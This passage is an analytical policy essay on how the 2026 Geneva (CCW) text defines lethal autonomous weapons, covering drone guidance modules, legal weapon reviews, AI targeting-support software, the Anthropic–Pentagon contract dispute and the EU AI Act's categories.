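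The three verbs are joined by "and". France took this to mean that the text excludes a system with autonomy in only one part of the process. That reading would exclude most of the Ukrainian drones in the CSIS study, because a person chose the target and software flew the last stretch. Yet even when a weapon searches for targets on its own, people do part of the identifying. *Target Selection by Machines*, an analysis from the Lieber Institute at the US military academy at West Point, says that before launch, people set the criteria for a category of targets, the profile that the machine will match against, and how confident a match has to be. It concludes that neither identification nor selection is ever fully automated, and that arguing over the verbs matters less than working out which of these tasks people perform.

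### A weapon that can kill but need not

"Lethal" was in the Group's mandate from the start, although IHL does not define the word and protects civilians from injury as well as death. Russia argued that a text without a reference to death would also cover machines that only destroy infrastructure, and would exceed the mandate. The United States and South Korea asked for "lethal force". Panama's delegate objected that a civilian attacked by such a weapon might lose a limb and survive, and in den Bosch acknowledged in reply that he needed a reference to lethal force to get consensus. Brazil proposed "physical force" and Switzerland "force".

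He had also warned against making death a condition, since nobody knows whether a weapon will kill until after someone has used it. The adopted phrase, "in a way that results in loss of life", does not require that anyone die. The Chair's recorded understanding is that the system need only be *capable* of engaging a target in this way. Subparagraph (b), in the drafts since at least December 2025, also keeps a LAWS within the text even when someone uses it only to destroy objects or cause injury. A drone that hunts radar stations is therefore covered if its warhead could kill the crew. A jammer that only blocks radio signals would normally be outside. Nearly all explosive weapons can kill, so the long argument over lethality removed few weapons from the text.

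### Who chose the target

Every weapon carries out some human decision, so the hardest part of the drafting was to state which decisions are enough to exclude a weapon from the definition. The December 2025 draft had one sentence on this, under which an operator did not exclude a system by setting the parameters of the target. By August 2026, subparagraph (a) had two sentences. Under the first, a system is still covered when a human has determined only a set of potential targets or their characteristics. Under the second, a system is not covered when the personnel who plan, decide on or carry out the attack determine the specific target or group of targets.

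The word "group" nearly made the first sentence ineffective. Pakistan's delegate pointed out that soldiers often identify a group by its characteristics, so if "all armoured vehicles in this valley" counted as a group, the definition would not cover a weapon that chose among them. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which takes part as an observer, feared that someone could read "specific group of targets" as covering "tanks in general", and asked for "group of specific targets" instead. In den Bosch kept the existing phrase because the ICRC's version would make each member of the group an individual target, and the word "group" would be redundant. Russia would also not have accepted the ICRC's word order.

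The Chair's recorded understanding still gives the ICRC much of what it wanted. According to the United Nations transcript, a specific group is one that the personnel have themselves determined, such as "a particular formation". If the machine decides what to hit within a category or class, the first sentence applies and the definition still covers the weapon. This protection is weaker than wording in the text would be, because later negotiators may not feel bound by a statement that the Chair read out on the last day.

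Delegates also disagreed about timing. A weapon might lie dormant for weeks after its crew chose a target, by which point, as Ireland put it, the crew's assessment has degraded. At Brazil's prompting, in den Bosch's redraft of 31 August required the personnel to determine "the moment of engagement" as well as the target. Türkiye objected that a weapon would then need to pass two tests instead of one to get out of the category, so fire-and-forget missiles, whose crew chooses the target but not the exact second of impact, would fall in. Singapore mentioned torpedoes and India mentioned cruise missiles. Pakistan wanted the change for the same reason. Britain suggested the wording "circumstances of engagement", and the United States suggested "the timing of the attack". On 3 September, in den Bosch was still asking delegates not to touch the paragraph while he thought about it. The understandings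 he recorded the next day deal with who picks the target and do not mention when the weapon strikes.

India and Singapore argued that limits on time and area should stay among the draft's duties and out of its description of the weapon. This is usually sound drafting, because a time limit in the description determines whether a missile is covered at all, while a time limit among the duties restricts how long the crew may leave a covered weapon running.

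### A loitering munition, a missile-defence gun and a landmine

A loitering munition is a drone with a warhead that circles until it has a target. Suppose an operator sees a tank on the video feed and marks it, and the munition follows and strikes it. Paragraph 25 does not apply, because the personnel determined the specific target. If the operator instead sends the munition to search a district for any tank, paragraph 25 does apply, because "tank" is a class. Now suppose the operator spots a column of six tanks and orders an attack on it, and the munition selects which tank to hit. Under the Chair's understanding, the column is a formation that the personnel identified, so the munition is outside the text even though it selected the tank. If the column scatters and mixes with other vehicles before the munition arrives, it is much less clear whether the text applies.

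The first two cases involve identical hardware and software. A US statement to the talks, *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), makes the same point about the US military's definitions, under which the same munition is semi-autonomous when the operator picks the tank and autonomous when the munition does. Classifying a munition by how it is used fits awkwardly with a test of capability. The most workable reading is that the munition's capability makes it a LAWS, but a particular attack is excluded when the operator chooses the target. A manufacturer or a government lawyer reviewing the munition before purchase would then have to treat it as a LAWS, because they cannot tell from inspecting it how a crew will use it.

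Many warships carry a radar-guided gun such as the American Phalanx, which in automatic mode detects, tracks and fires at an incoming missile because the crew may have only seconds to react. People set the criteria in advance but don't choose the particular missile. Subparagraph (b) keeps the gun within the definition because, although a missile has no one aboard, the gun could also kill the crew of an aircraft. On 31 August, Czechia warned against including such defences and the systems that protect armoured vehicles from rockets. The Chair's recorded understandings don't exempt them, although the drafts of subparagraph (c) left room to exclude some types of weapon later. Even if the definition covers the gun, a navy may keep it, but would have to show that people exercise judgment and control over it. It can do this by deciding when to switch on the automatic mode and by watching while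 it runs.

An ordinary landmine is the most doubtful case. It has an explosive and a fuze that operate together, and it can kill without anyone operating it. But its fuze reacts to a few kilograms of pressure, whether from a soldier, a child or a sheep, so it is a stretch to say that it "identifies" or "selects" anything. The paragraph does not define those verbs. Chile's delegate noted that it isn't restricted to systems with AI, so a mine is not excluded just for being simple. A sea mine that detects the engine noise of a particular class of submarine and then launches a torpedo at it easily fits all three verbs. Britain opposed the "moment of engagement" wording partly because it might cover mines, which other treaties, including a CCW protocol, already regulate.

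### American, Chinese and Red Cross definitions

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Sari (2026), who compares the main definitions in a paper on target selection, uses the version of 25 January 2023 and points out that the "operator" must be a person. The directive's definition does not require lethality, so it is wider than the one American diplomats sought in Geneva. The directive expressly includes systems that a human supervises and can override. It classes weapons as semi-autonomous if they engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, which is clearly similar to the Chair's wording in subparagraph (a).

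The directive requires senior officials to approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but it generally exempts supervised defences against fast incoming attacks, like the naval gun, from this approval. It explicitly excludes mines. In a commentary for the Washington think tank CNAS (2023), Paul Scharre observed that the 2012 version required a limit only on time and that the new one added geography, so the department "cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography".

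China's definition is by far the narrowest. Its 2018 working paper listed five features of a lethal autonomous weapons system: it is lethal, no human intervenes at any point in its task, nobody can stop it once it has started, it kills regardless of conditions and targets, and it learns by itself in ways that exceed human expectations. China had announced that year that it would support a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but under this definition the ban would have covered almost nothing, because few commanders would want such a machine. A buried landmine has the first four features but not the fifth. The August 2026 proposal about weapons designed primarily to kill was looser than this list but also tended to narrow the definition.

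The ICRC's definition is the broadest and shortest. It covers any weapon system that can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has activated it (ICRC 2026, a position paper on autonomous weapons and IHL). It does not require lethality or a separate act of identification. The ICRC has described mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons.

| Definition | Loitering munition sent to find any tank | Naval gun in automatic mode | Pressure-fuzed landmine |
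|---|---|---|---|
| GGE, paragraph 25 | Covered | Covered | Doubtful |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Covered | Covered, with lighter approval | Excluded by name |
| China, 2018 | Not covered if the crew can call it off | Not covered, because the crew can switch it off | Not covered, because it cannot learn |
| ICRC | Covered | Covered | Covered |

Because of these differences, a count of the states that favour "a ban on autonomous weapons" is not very informative unless each state also says what it means by the term.

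### The ICRC's line between people and objects

Paragraph 25 treats weapons that target people and weapons that target radars alike. The ICRC wants to keep the description broad but apply different duties to the two kinds of weapon. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed prohibiting LAWS that are triggered by "the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile otherwise represents a person. The quoted words come almost directly from the 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel mines. They avoid the problem with "identify", since a crude sensor can respond to a person's presence without recognising anything.

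The main argument against autonomous weapons that target people is that a machine would have to judge whether each person is a lawful target. A tank is a military objective wherever it stands, but a soldier stops being a lawful target after surrendering or being too badly wounded to fight, and a civilian can look much like a fighter. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not carry a significant risk of unlawful killing. It also expects these weapons to spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals.

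Its second proposal would limit the remaining systems to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects are lawful targets only for a time. The working paper gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops and then returns to carrying passengers. A system programmed while the bus was a target may strike it after it is no longer a lawful one. The December 2025 draft would have restricted LAWS to "military objects" and to a defined perimeter, but the July draft no longer had the restriction on targets, and the ICRC asked for it to be restored.

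A rule about targets tracks the harm well, and some states want one. Sri Lanka called for an unconditional ban on anti-personnel systems, and the Holy See wanted a prohibition that also covered any use likely to cause incidental civilian deaths. The ICRC's rule concerns what triggers the weapon, so it would still let a machine kill people by destroying a tank with its crew inside. Russia had used the same distinction between people and objects to narrow what was covered, asking the Group to limit paragraph 25 to systems that cause death to a person. The ICRC's version would cover all autonomous weapons and make those aimed at people illegal.

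An inspector might not be able to verify a ban on weapons with human target profiles, because the target profile is part of the software and a drone that recognises trucks may need little retraining to recognise people. The ban could still give commanders and manufacturers a clear instruction, and make such a weapon unlawful before anyone fires it. *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published on the ICRC's Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog on 3 December, renewed the debate.

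### Türkiye's conditions and the Review Conference

Türkiye, a large exporter of armed drones, joined the consensus but attached a long list of conditions. Its delegate read them out on 4 September, a few hours before the Group was due to adopt the report, and asked for them to be put on the record. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye regards paragraph 25 as descriptive and open to later revision. It reads "must" throughout the text as only restating duties that each state already has. This matters because Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that requires legal reviews of new weapons. It does not accept that the text reflects customary law, which would bind states whether or not they had signed a treaty. It understands "control" and "human judgment" as creating no new legal standard and requiring no constant direct control, and it reads the text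 as allowing a weapon to navigate and protect itself within a mission that a human has authorised. Türkiye also holds that the text should not oblige anyone to share source code or training data, or become a step towards a binding treaty.

That last condition put Türkiye at odds with more than 70 states, which had backed the Group's text as a basis for negotiations by early September, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records a preparatory meeting the following week. Austria complained there that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute. It argued that more deliberation would not settle the remaining issues and wanted a mandate to negotiate a protocol. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions, thought that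 autonomous weapons could even reduce harm to civilians, and wanted the Group to remain a forum for discussion. Britain asked for a mandate that could command broad support, and China for one that was "mutually acceptable", but neither committed to a legal form.

The Review Conference, which the CCW's parties hold every five years or so, ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Jurist reported that major military powers, including the United States and Russia, blocked the mandate under the consensus rule. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and maintained that existing IHL was enough. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to a binding instrument.

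The parties settled on a two-year mandate for the Group to "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028. They will decide only after the drafting whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The Swiss president of the conference called this a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate diluted. The open question of legal form will affect how the Group handles paragraph 25, because states that would accept a broad description in a voluntary framework have much more reason to seek exemptions for their own weapons if the same words will bind them.

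## What the weapon definition misses when autonomy is software

Paragraph 25, the Geneva description of an autonomous weapon, suits a finished machine that an official can test at a firing range. Armies now also get autonomy as an add-on for a cheap drone, a link between sensors and guns, a program that recommends targets, or a general language model used mostly for paperwork. Software can change whether a weapon meets the Geneva description without any change to its hardware, and some software can influence who is killed without meeting the description at all.

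### A cheap module on an ordinary drone

The Fourth Law, a company founded in Kyiv in 2023, makes a guidance module called the TFL-1 for first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers through a video feed. *Two Ukrainian companies launch mass production of autonomous drones* (Hubina, 2025) describes a fire-and-forget system in which the onboard computer takes control once a target is in view and steers the drone into it, even if the enemy jams the radio link. According to UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming*, the module guides the drone over the last 400 to 500 metres.

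RBC-Ukraine gives the module's price as $50 to $100. Vyriy priced its Vyriy-10 drone with the module at 18,500 hryvnias, and The Fourth Law's chief executive, Yaroslav Azhniuk, said the module adds 10%, or about 1,700 hryvnias, to the cost. He also said it makes strikes two to four times as effective, which would cut the drone cost of each successful strike to between 28% and 55% of what it was. The effectiveness estimate comes from the seller, but any improvement above 10% would pay for the module, so armies have little reason to go without one.

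Production is already large. In July 2026, DroneXL reported that Ukrainian factories were making tens of thousands of drones with TFL modules every month. The Fourth Law has since merged with the camera maker Odd Systems. Together, their cameras and autonomy modules are on hundreds of thousands of combat drones from over 200 manufacturers, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Companies The Fourth Law and Odd Systems Join Forces* (2026). Some of those drones may carry only a camera. More than 70 Ukrainian units use the autonomy systems. The drone maker Skyfall and the Swiss-American firm Auterion are delivering another 50,000 Shrike drones with Auterion's Skynode S guidance system, according to Rozouvan's *Skyfall and Auterion delivering Shrike UAVs with Skynode S autonomy to Ukraine* (2026).

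Most of these drones are probably outside paragraph 25 when their crews use them as described. A Shrike pilot marks a target on the video, and the drone locks on and flies into it, so a person has determined the specific target. The Institute for the Study of War found that drones with machine learning still needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target. But some drones have gone further, such as the Molniya that picked its own target at Zaporizhzhia. Azhniuk told the Kyiv Independent in 2025 that guidance over the last stretch is the first of five steps towards drones that need no pilot. CSIS found that the range of recognition software had also grown, from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat.

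A drone that can recognise an armoured vehicle a kilometre away, and can fly itself into a vehicle the pilot has marked, needs only permission to do the marking itself. A supplier could grant that permission in a software update. Startup Reporter's *Ukrainian Defence Tech Startup The Fourth Law Raises Funding* says the TFL-1 fits any FPV drone and allows over-the-air updates. Because the test in paragraph 25 is what a system can do, the drone would become a LAWS when someone installed the update, even if the crew never used the new function.

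If a supplier ships a drone with the function switched off, the text does not settle whether the drone counts as capable because the crew can change a setting, or only after they have changed it. The question already matters for the TFL-1, for which RBC-Ukraine lists three modes: manual tracking, "AI targeting", and a neural-network mode for armoured targets. The names alone are not enough to tell whether the computer ever chooses between two vehicles, so a reviewer would have to test the software or read the code.

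### Who reviews the update

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I sets out the main international duty to review new weapons in advance. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The duty falls on states, so it does not directly bind the 200 manufacturers or the company that writes the update.

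Ukraine and Russia are both parties to the protocol. Ukraine must review the Shrike because it is the state adopting the weapon. Germany, also a party, is reportedly paying for the drones, and workers there install the guidance system. Whether Germany must review them too depends on whether paying for another army's weapons counts as acquiring them. If a Ukrainian unit adds modules in its own workshop, the state is still responsible, but its lawyers may never hear about the change. Procurement is the best place to catch such changes. Ukraine's official register of military products lists both the TFL-1 and a complete drone that carries it, and Ukraine could add a legal review to the registration process.

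Software keeps changing after a weapon is procured, however. Article 36 does not define when a modified weapon is new. The Red Cross's 2006 guide to these reviews tells states to repeat them when a modification alters a weapon's function. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires fresh testing after changes to a system's operating state, including changes that come from machine learning. Neither text gives a numerical threshold or a list that would let a lawyer quickly identify which updates require a new review or fresh testing.

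Recognition models need continual retraining because the enemy changes its camouflage and decoys, as CSIS points out. Requiring a full legal review each time would force the army to choose between using outdated software and deploying updates without review, but if no retraining required one, the original review would soon be out of date. A state could instead approve a range of software versions in advance, defined by named target types, a maximum error rate in a standard test, a limit on flying time, and a requirement that the pilot confirm the target. Routine retraining would then need only the test, while an update that added people as a target type or removed the pilot's confirmation would reopen the review. The purchase contract would have to require the supplier to describe each update honestly, since Article 36 does not.

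### A weapon that changes from one engagement to the next

Updates change a weapon over weeks or months, but a network can change it between shots. Suppose a brigade connects four sensors, two analysis programs and three weapons. A reconnaissance drone films a truck, a program on a server classifies it, and a strike drone attacks. Minutes later a radar detects a second vehicle, the other program checks the data, and a gun fires. If each engagement uses one item of each kind, the brigade can form 4 × 2 × 3 = 24 combinations, and a fifth sensor would add six more.

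Aurel Sari's doubts about the phrase "operating together" matter most for networks like this one. In EJIL: Talk! in October 2026, he pointed out that the part that finds, validates or strikes a target may change with the circumstances. The combination that qualifies as a LAWS is therefore "not static", and it may be impossible to identify beforehand.

He then argues that the word "capable", read literally, might bring in individual sensors and programs merely because they could contribute to finding, selecting and engaging a target. Armies might have to treat equipment that is neither a weapon nor a means of warfare as part of a weapon system, and Article 36 might then require them to review it. The Zvook microphones, for example, identify drones and missiles by sound and at present are used to warn people. If an army fed their output straight into an automatic gun, they would help the gun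 find its targets, and on Sari's literal reading the possibility of that connection might be enough to include them.

Sari does not think this breadth is necessarily a flaw, and the text can be read more narrowly. Grammatically, the *combination* has to be capable of identifying, selecting and engaging, so a microphone with no link to a gun does not qualify. A report adopted in Geneva also cannot amend the scope of Article 36. The consequence Sari describes follows only if states use paragraph 25 to decide what counts as a weapon under Article 36. Some may well do so, because few other agreed texts describe autonomous weapons, but Türkiye has already stated that the text creates no new duties for it.

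Even on the narrower reading, a lawyer has to decide what to review. The better choice is the connection that lets an analysis program send a target to a weapon, together with the conditions for using it, such as which sensors may supply the data and whether a person must approve. Reviewing only the gun would leave out the software that chooses its targets, and reviewing all 24 combinations separately would be slow and would miss any added later. Article 36 covers methods of warfare as well as weapons, so there is a legal basis for reviewing the whole procedure. The army would then need a new review if it loosened those conditions, but not if it added another camera of an approved type.

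### Software that proposes targets and people who approve them

In many armies, that connection still runs through a person. A *decision-support system* combines intelligence such as images, intercepted calls and location data to propose or rank targets. An officer approves or rejects each proposal, and a separate crew carries out the approved strikes.

SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, concluded that an earlier draft of the Geneva text would not cover such software, although some participants in the debate think the software raises similar legal and humanitarian concerns. The adopted wording normally excludes it too, because the officer's approval is an intervention by a human being and the officer is, on paper, one of the personnel who determine the specific target. Subparagraph (a) doesn't specify how much thought the officer must give the decision. The Geneva duty to exercise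 human judgment and control therefore applies to a drone that may choose one tank in an empty valley, but not to a program that proposes thousands of people for bombing, if someone approves each name.

There is good evidence that armed forces use this kind of software, but much less evidence of how carefully people check its output. The American military has confirmed using AI tools in the 2026 conflict with Iran and maintains that humans make the final decisions (Fox News, *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). SIPRI says Israel has reportedly used decision-support software for targeting in Gaza. The most detailed account, published by +972 Magazine in April 2024, relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. It described a system called Lavender that had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds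 on each target, mainly to check that the target was a man, although the army knew that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants, called its systems tools for analysts, and said that analysts must examine each target independently. Outsiders cannot resolve this disagreement without the approval records.

When a program proposes targets, the checks officers make before approving them tend to become short. Suppose it proposes 100 targets a day. An officer who spends 20 seconds on each finishes in 33 minutes. At half an hour each, the same list takes 50 hours, or more than six eight-hour shifts. Before the army had the program, finding targets took most of the effort, so analysts had usually studied a target for some time before anyone proposed it. With the program, approval becomes the slow step, and commanders who want more strikes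 will press officers to speed it up.

Critics call the result nominal control, because people tend to trust a machine that is usually right, and an officer who sees only a name and a score has no independent basis for refusing. Defenders answer that people working alone also make mistakes, from tiredness or incomplete information, and that software can compare more sources than an analyst has time to read. Both arguments can be right. A program might reduce mistakes per strike and still increase the total if the army strikes much more often. With an error rate of 20%, an army that makes 10 strikes a day hits two wrong targets a day. If the program halves the error rate but raises the number of daily strikes to 100, the army hits ten.

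A rule could define approval to require that the officer has access to the underlying evidence, enough time to examine it, and the authority to refuse without penalty, and that every decision is recorded. A reviewer could learn something from the rejection rate, since an officer who approves all of 1,000 proposals from a program with a known 10% error rate is almost certainly not checking them. The adopted definition might also cover some of these systems. If an operator can switch the approval step to automatic, and the software can then send targets directly to a weapon, the combination can work without human intervention. Whether the definition covers it before anyone makes that change is unresolved, as it is for the drone with a disabled function.

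### A general model and the contract over its use

A general language model fits paragraph 25 even less well. Translating documents, writing code or summarising intelligence doesn't make it a weapon. If an army connected the model to a drone's controls and let it choose targets, the combination would fall within the definition, with the model as one component. The model file could be identical in both cases, and its developer might not know about the connection. In the United States, a supplier's contract set the limit on this use, and the government and the supplier fought over that limit in 2026.

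The supplier was Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Claude in connection with military operations in 2024, according to an appeals court order quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). Anthropic's usage policy for the department allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) explains that these limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see directly how the department used the model. A monitoring program scored prompts for risk, but it could not block anything, and Anthropic could not read the scores.

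In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. On 24 February 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would treat Claude as a danger to national security. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which would treat Claude as essential to national security, to compel the company to supply it without restrictions.

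Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and on 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk. Days later the department's chief information officer ordered the products removed within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026). Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September the department was about to finish moving its classified AI work to other models.

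Two courts have since reached opposite results under different statutes. On 27 August the district court in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it due process, and had no legal basis for a designation under a defence procurement law. It granted a permanent injunction but left the department free to choose another supplier. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the department's separate exclusion of Claude under a 2018 supply chain law, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. The vote was two to one, and the majority considered the Secretary responsible for balancing the risks of new technology. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v.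 United States Department of War* listed as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Software updates also became central to this dispute. The government first warned that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during an operation, but it later dropped that argument, and the district court found it undisputed that the company had no such access. The government still feared that Anthropic might deliberately deliver a sabotaged new version. The court saw no evidence that it would, and the government conceded that Claude was in itself no riskier than any other "black box" model. A customer that cannot inspect a model has to trust its supplier at every update, much as a drone reviewer does.

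The contract had one clear strength as a way to regulate military AI, which was that it named the use directly, so it did not matter whether Claude counted as a weapon or a component. But it depended on one supplier. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, and a customer can escape a restriction by switching to a supplier that does not impose it. An army that runs an open-weight model is even harder to restrict, because the developer has no account to suspend even if the licence forbids military use.

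There is also an objection of principle. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which supported the government in the appeals court, argues that a company can decline military business but should not become embedded in military systems and keep a private veto over lawful operations. Elected governments do have a better claim than companies to set the terms of war. However, Anthropic claimed that its model was unreliable for a certain task, and a manufacturer is well placed to give such a warning. A government can consider it without giving up the final decision. A statute or treaty could set the same limit for every supplier, and a company could not drop it in the next negotiation.

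### Whether existing law already covers every use

In all four cases, states that oppose new rules can reply that IHL governs attacks whatever tool the attacker uses. On this view, a commander cannot escape the law by calling a program a database, and the law still covers attacks that paragraph 25 leaves out. This is correct for attacks in war, because the duties to distinguish civilians from fighters, to avoid excessive civilian harm and to take precautions do not depend on the definition of a LAWS. The contract term "all lawful uses" reflects much the same idea, since it forbids only what the law already forbids.

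| Case | What existing law requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Drone with an added module | Attacks only on lawful targets, and a review of new weapons by parties to Additional Protocol I | Which update makes a weapon new |
| Changing network | Feasible precautions in every attack | Which sensors and programs belong in a review |
| Software that proposes targets | Everything feasible to verify each target | How long a check must take and what evidence the officer must see |
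| General model | The same duties in any attack that it supports | What the developer must test or disclose |

IHL requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful, so much depends on what counts as feasible. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Sari, 2026) examines how this duty applies to machines. A commander with 100 proposals a day would have a weak argument that half an hour on each is not feasible, because the army chose to generate that many and could approve fewer. But IHL sets no minimum time, and a court would probably consider the question only after the strike, if at all.

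Individual responsibility is also hard to establish. The war crime of attacking civilians generally requires intent, which an officer who relied on a program's mistaken output may not have had. The state remains responsible for an unlawful attack, but investigators need records to trace the error to a person or the program, and IHL doesn't require targeting programs to keep logs. Article 36's duty to review a weapon before its first use binds only parties to the protocol. The United States and Israel are not parties, though the United States reviews weapons under its own policy.

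IHL also applies only in connection with armed conflict. It does not cover the second of Anthropic's two limits, the mass surveillance of Americans at home, which falls under constitutional and domestic law. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, covers many civilian uses but excludes systems that serve exclusively military purposes.

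## How the EU AI Act divides systems, models and uses

The European Union's AI Act has several regulated units. It bans certain practices, sets stricter duties for systems that belong to certain products or serve certain purposes, and has a separate chapter for the models inside those systems. The same software can fall under several of these rules at once, and a different company may be responsible for complying with each.

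The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) places most duties on the *provider*, which develops a system or model and supplies it under its own name. It places fewer on the *deployer*, the organisation or professional that uses a system.

| Part of the Act | Regulated unit | Trigger | Main duty-holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 5 | A practice, such as social scoring | The purpose, effect or setting matches a ban | Provider and deployer |
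| Article 6(1), Annex I | An AI system in a regulated product | It is the product or a safety component, and the product needs a third-party check | Provider |
| Article 6(2), Annex III | An AI system with a listed purpose | The provider intends it for a use on the list | Provider |
| Article 3(63), Chapter V | A general-purpose AI model | The model can do a wide range of distinct tasks | The model's provider |

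### Systems, banned practices and high-risk uses

Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. It may adapt after release but need not. The 2021 draft used a list of techniques instead of this inference test. Suppose an employer's spreadsheet gives job applicants two points for a degree and one for each year of experience. The spreadsheet falls outside the definition because people wrote its rules, but a program that learned its own point system from the firm's past hiring would fall inside it. Both could produce the same unfair ranking, so the definition is too narrow if the aim is fair hiring, although discrimination law applies to both.

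Meeting the definition brings few duties by itself. The heaviest consequences come from Article 5, which bans certain practices. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, lists nine, including social scoring, untargeted scraping of images to build face-recognition databases, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Whether a use is banned can depend on the setting. An employer may not use software that infers employees' moods from their faces. The same software is normally classified as high-risk instead if a shop uses it on customers or an employer uses it for medical or safety reasons, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

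The Act permits high-risk systems, but their providers must manage the risks, keep technical documentation, make human oversight possible and show that the system complies before they supply it. A system can be high-risk in two ways. Article 6(1) relies on older product-safety laws, listed in Annex I, which cover goods such as medical devices and toys. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product or a safety component of one, and the older law requires a third-party check.

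The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, narrowed the term "safety component". A system now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Software that stops a lift door from closing on a passenger has such a function, while software that only shortens waiting times does not.

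Article 6(2) classifies AI systems by purpose instead of by product. Annex III names eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Only the uses listed within each area count. Under employment, for example, the list includes a program that scores applicants but not one that tracks an employer's general reputation online. The European Commission describes the list as exhaustive, so an unlisted use is not high-risk under Article 6(2), however harmful it is. The Commission must review the list every year and can add uses without a new statute, under conditions set by the Act.

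### Why lawmakers added a chapter on models

The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI by risk and largely by purpose. This worked for a program that reads X-rays or scores loan applications, but the developer of a large language model cannot assign it a single purpose, because customers use it for thousands. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while the proposal was still under negotiation. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline by its research service, records that the Council and the Parliament added the chapter on general-purpose AI models.

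Regulating only finished systems would also have put some duties on the wrong companies. Hundreds of firms may build products on one model, and few of them can inspect or repair it. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) gives the example of a model that might reproduce sensitive data from its training. The model's developer can prevent this more reliably than hundreds of firms that each add a filter. But the developer knows less than those firms about where people will use the model, so the Act needs duties at both levels.

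Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model by its "significant generality". The model must be able to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and other companies must be able to build it into a variety of systems. It becomes part of an AI system only when other components, such as a user interface, are added. An object detector like YOLO probably falls outside the definition because it does only one kind of task, so the Act's chapter on these models probably would not have covered the vision model in the drone example.

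Providers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The Commission treats training compute above 10^23 FLOP as one sign that a model is general-purpose. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Both sets of duties apply regardless of the model's purpose.

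### Who decides what a system is for

Whether a system falls under Annex III depends largely on how its provider describes it. Article 3(12) defines the *intended purpose* as the use the provider intends, as stated in its instructions, sales materials, other statements and technical documentation. Like the purpose test that China wanted for autonomous weapons, this gives companies a reason to change the description. The Act makes that harder by counting advertising as well as the manual, so a company cannot promote a product to recruiters and then rely on a technical file that never mentions recruitment.

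The European Commission's draft guidelines, published for consultation on 19 May 2026, would further restrict the provider's choice. If a provider presents a system as "broadly applicable across a generality of contexts and functions" and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose. Excluding them in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote them. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes, and warns that it may be difficult to rebut.

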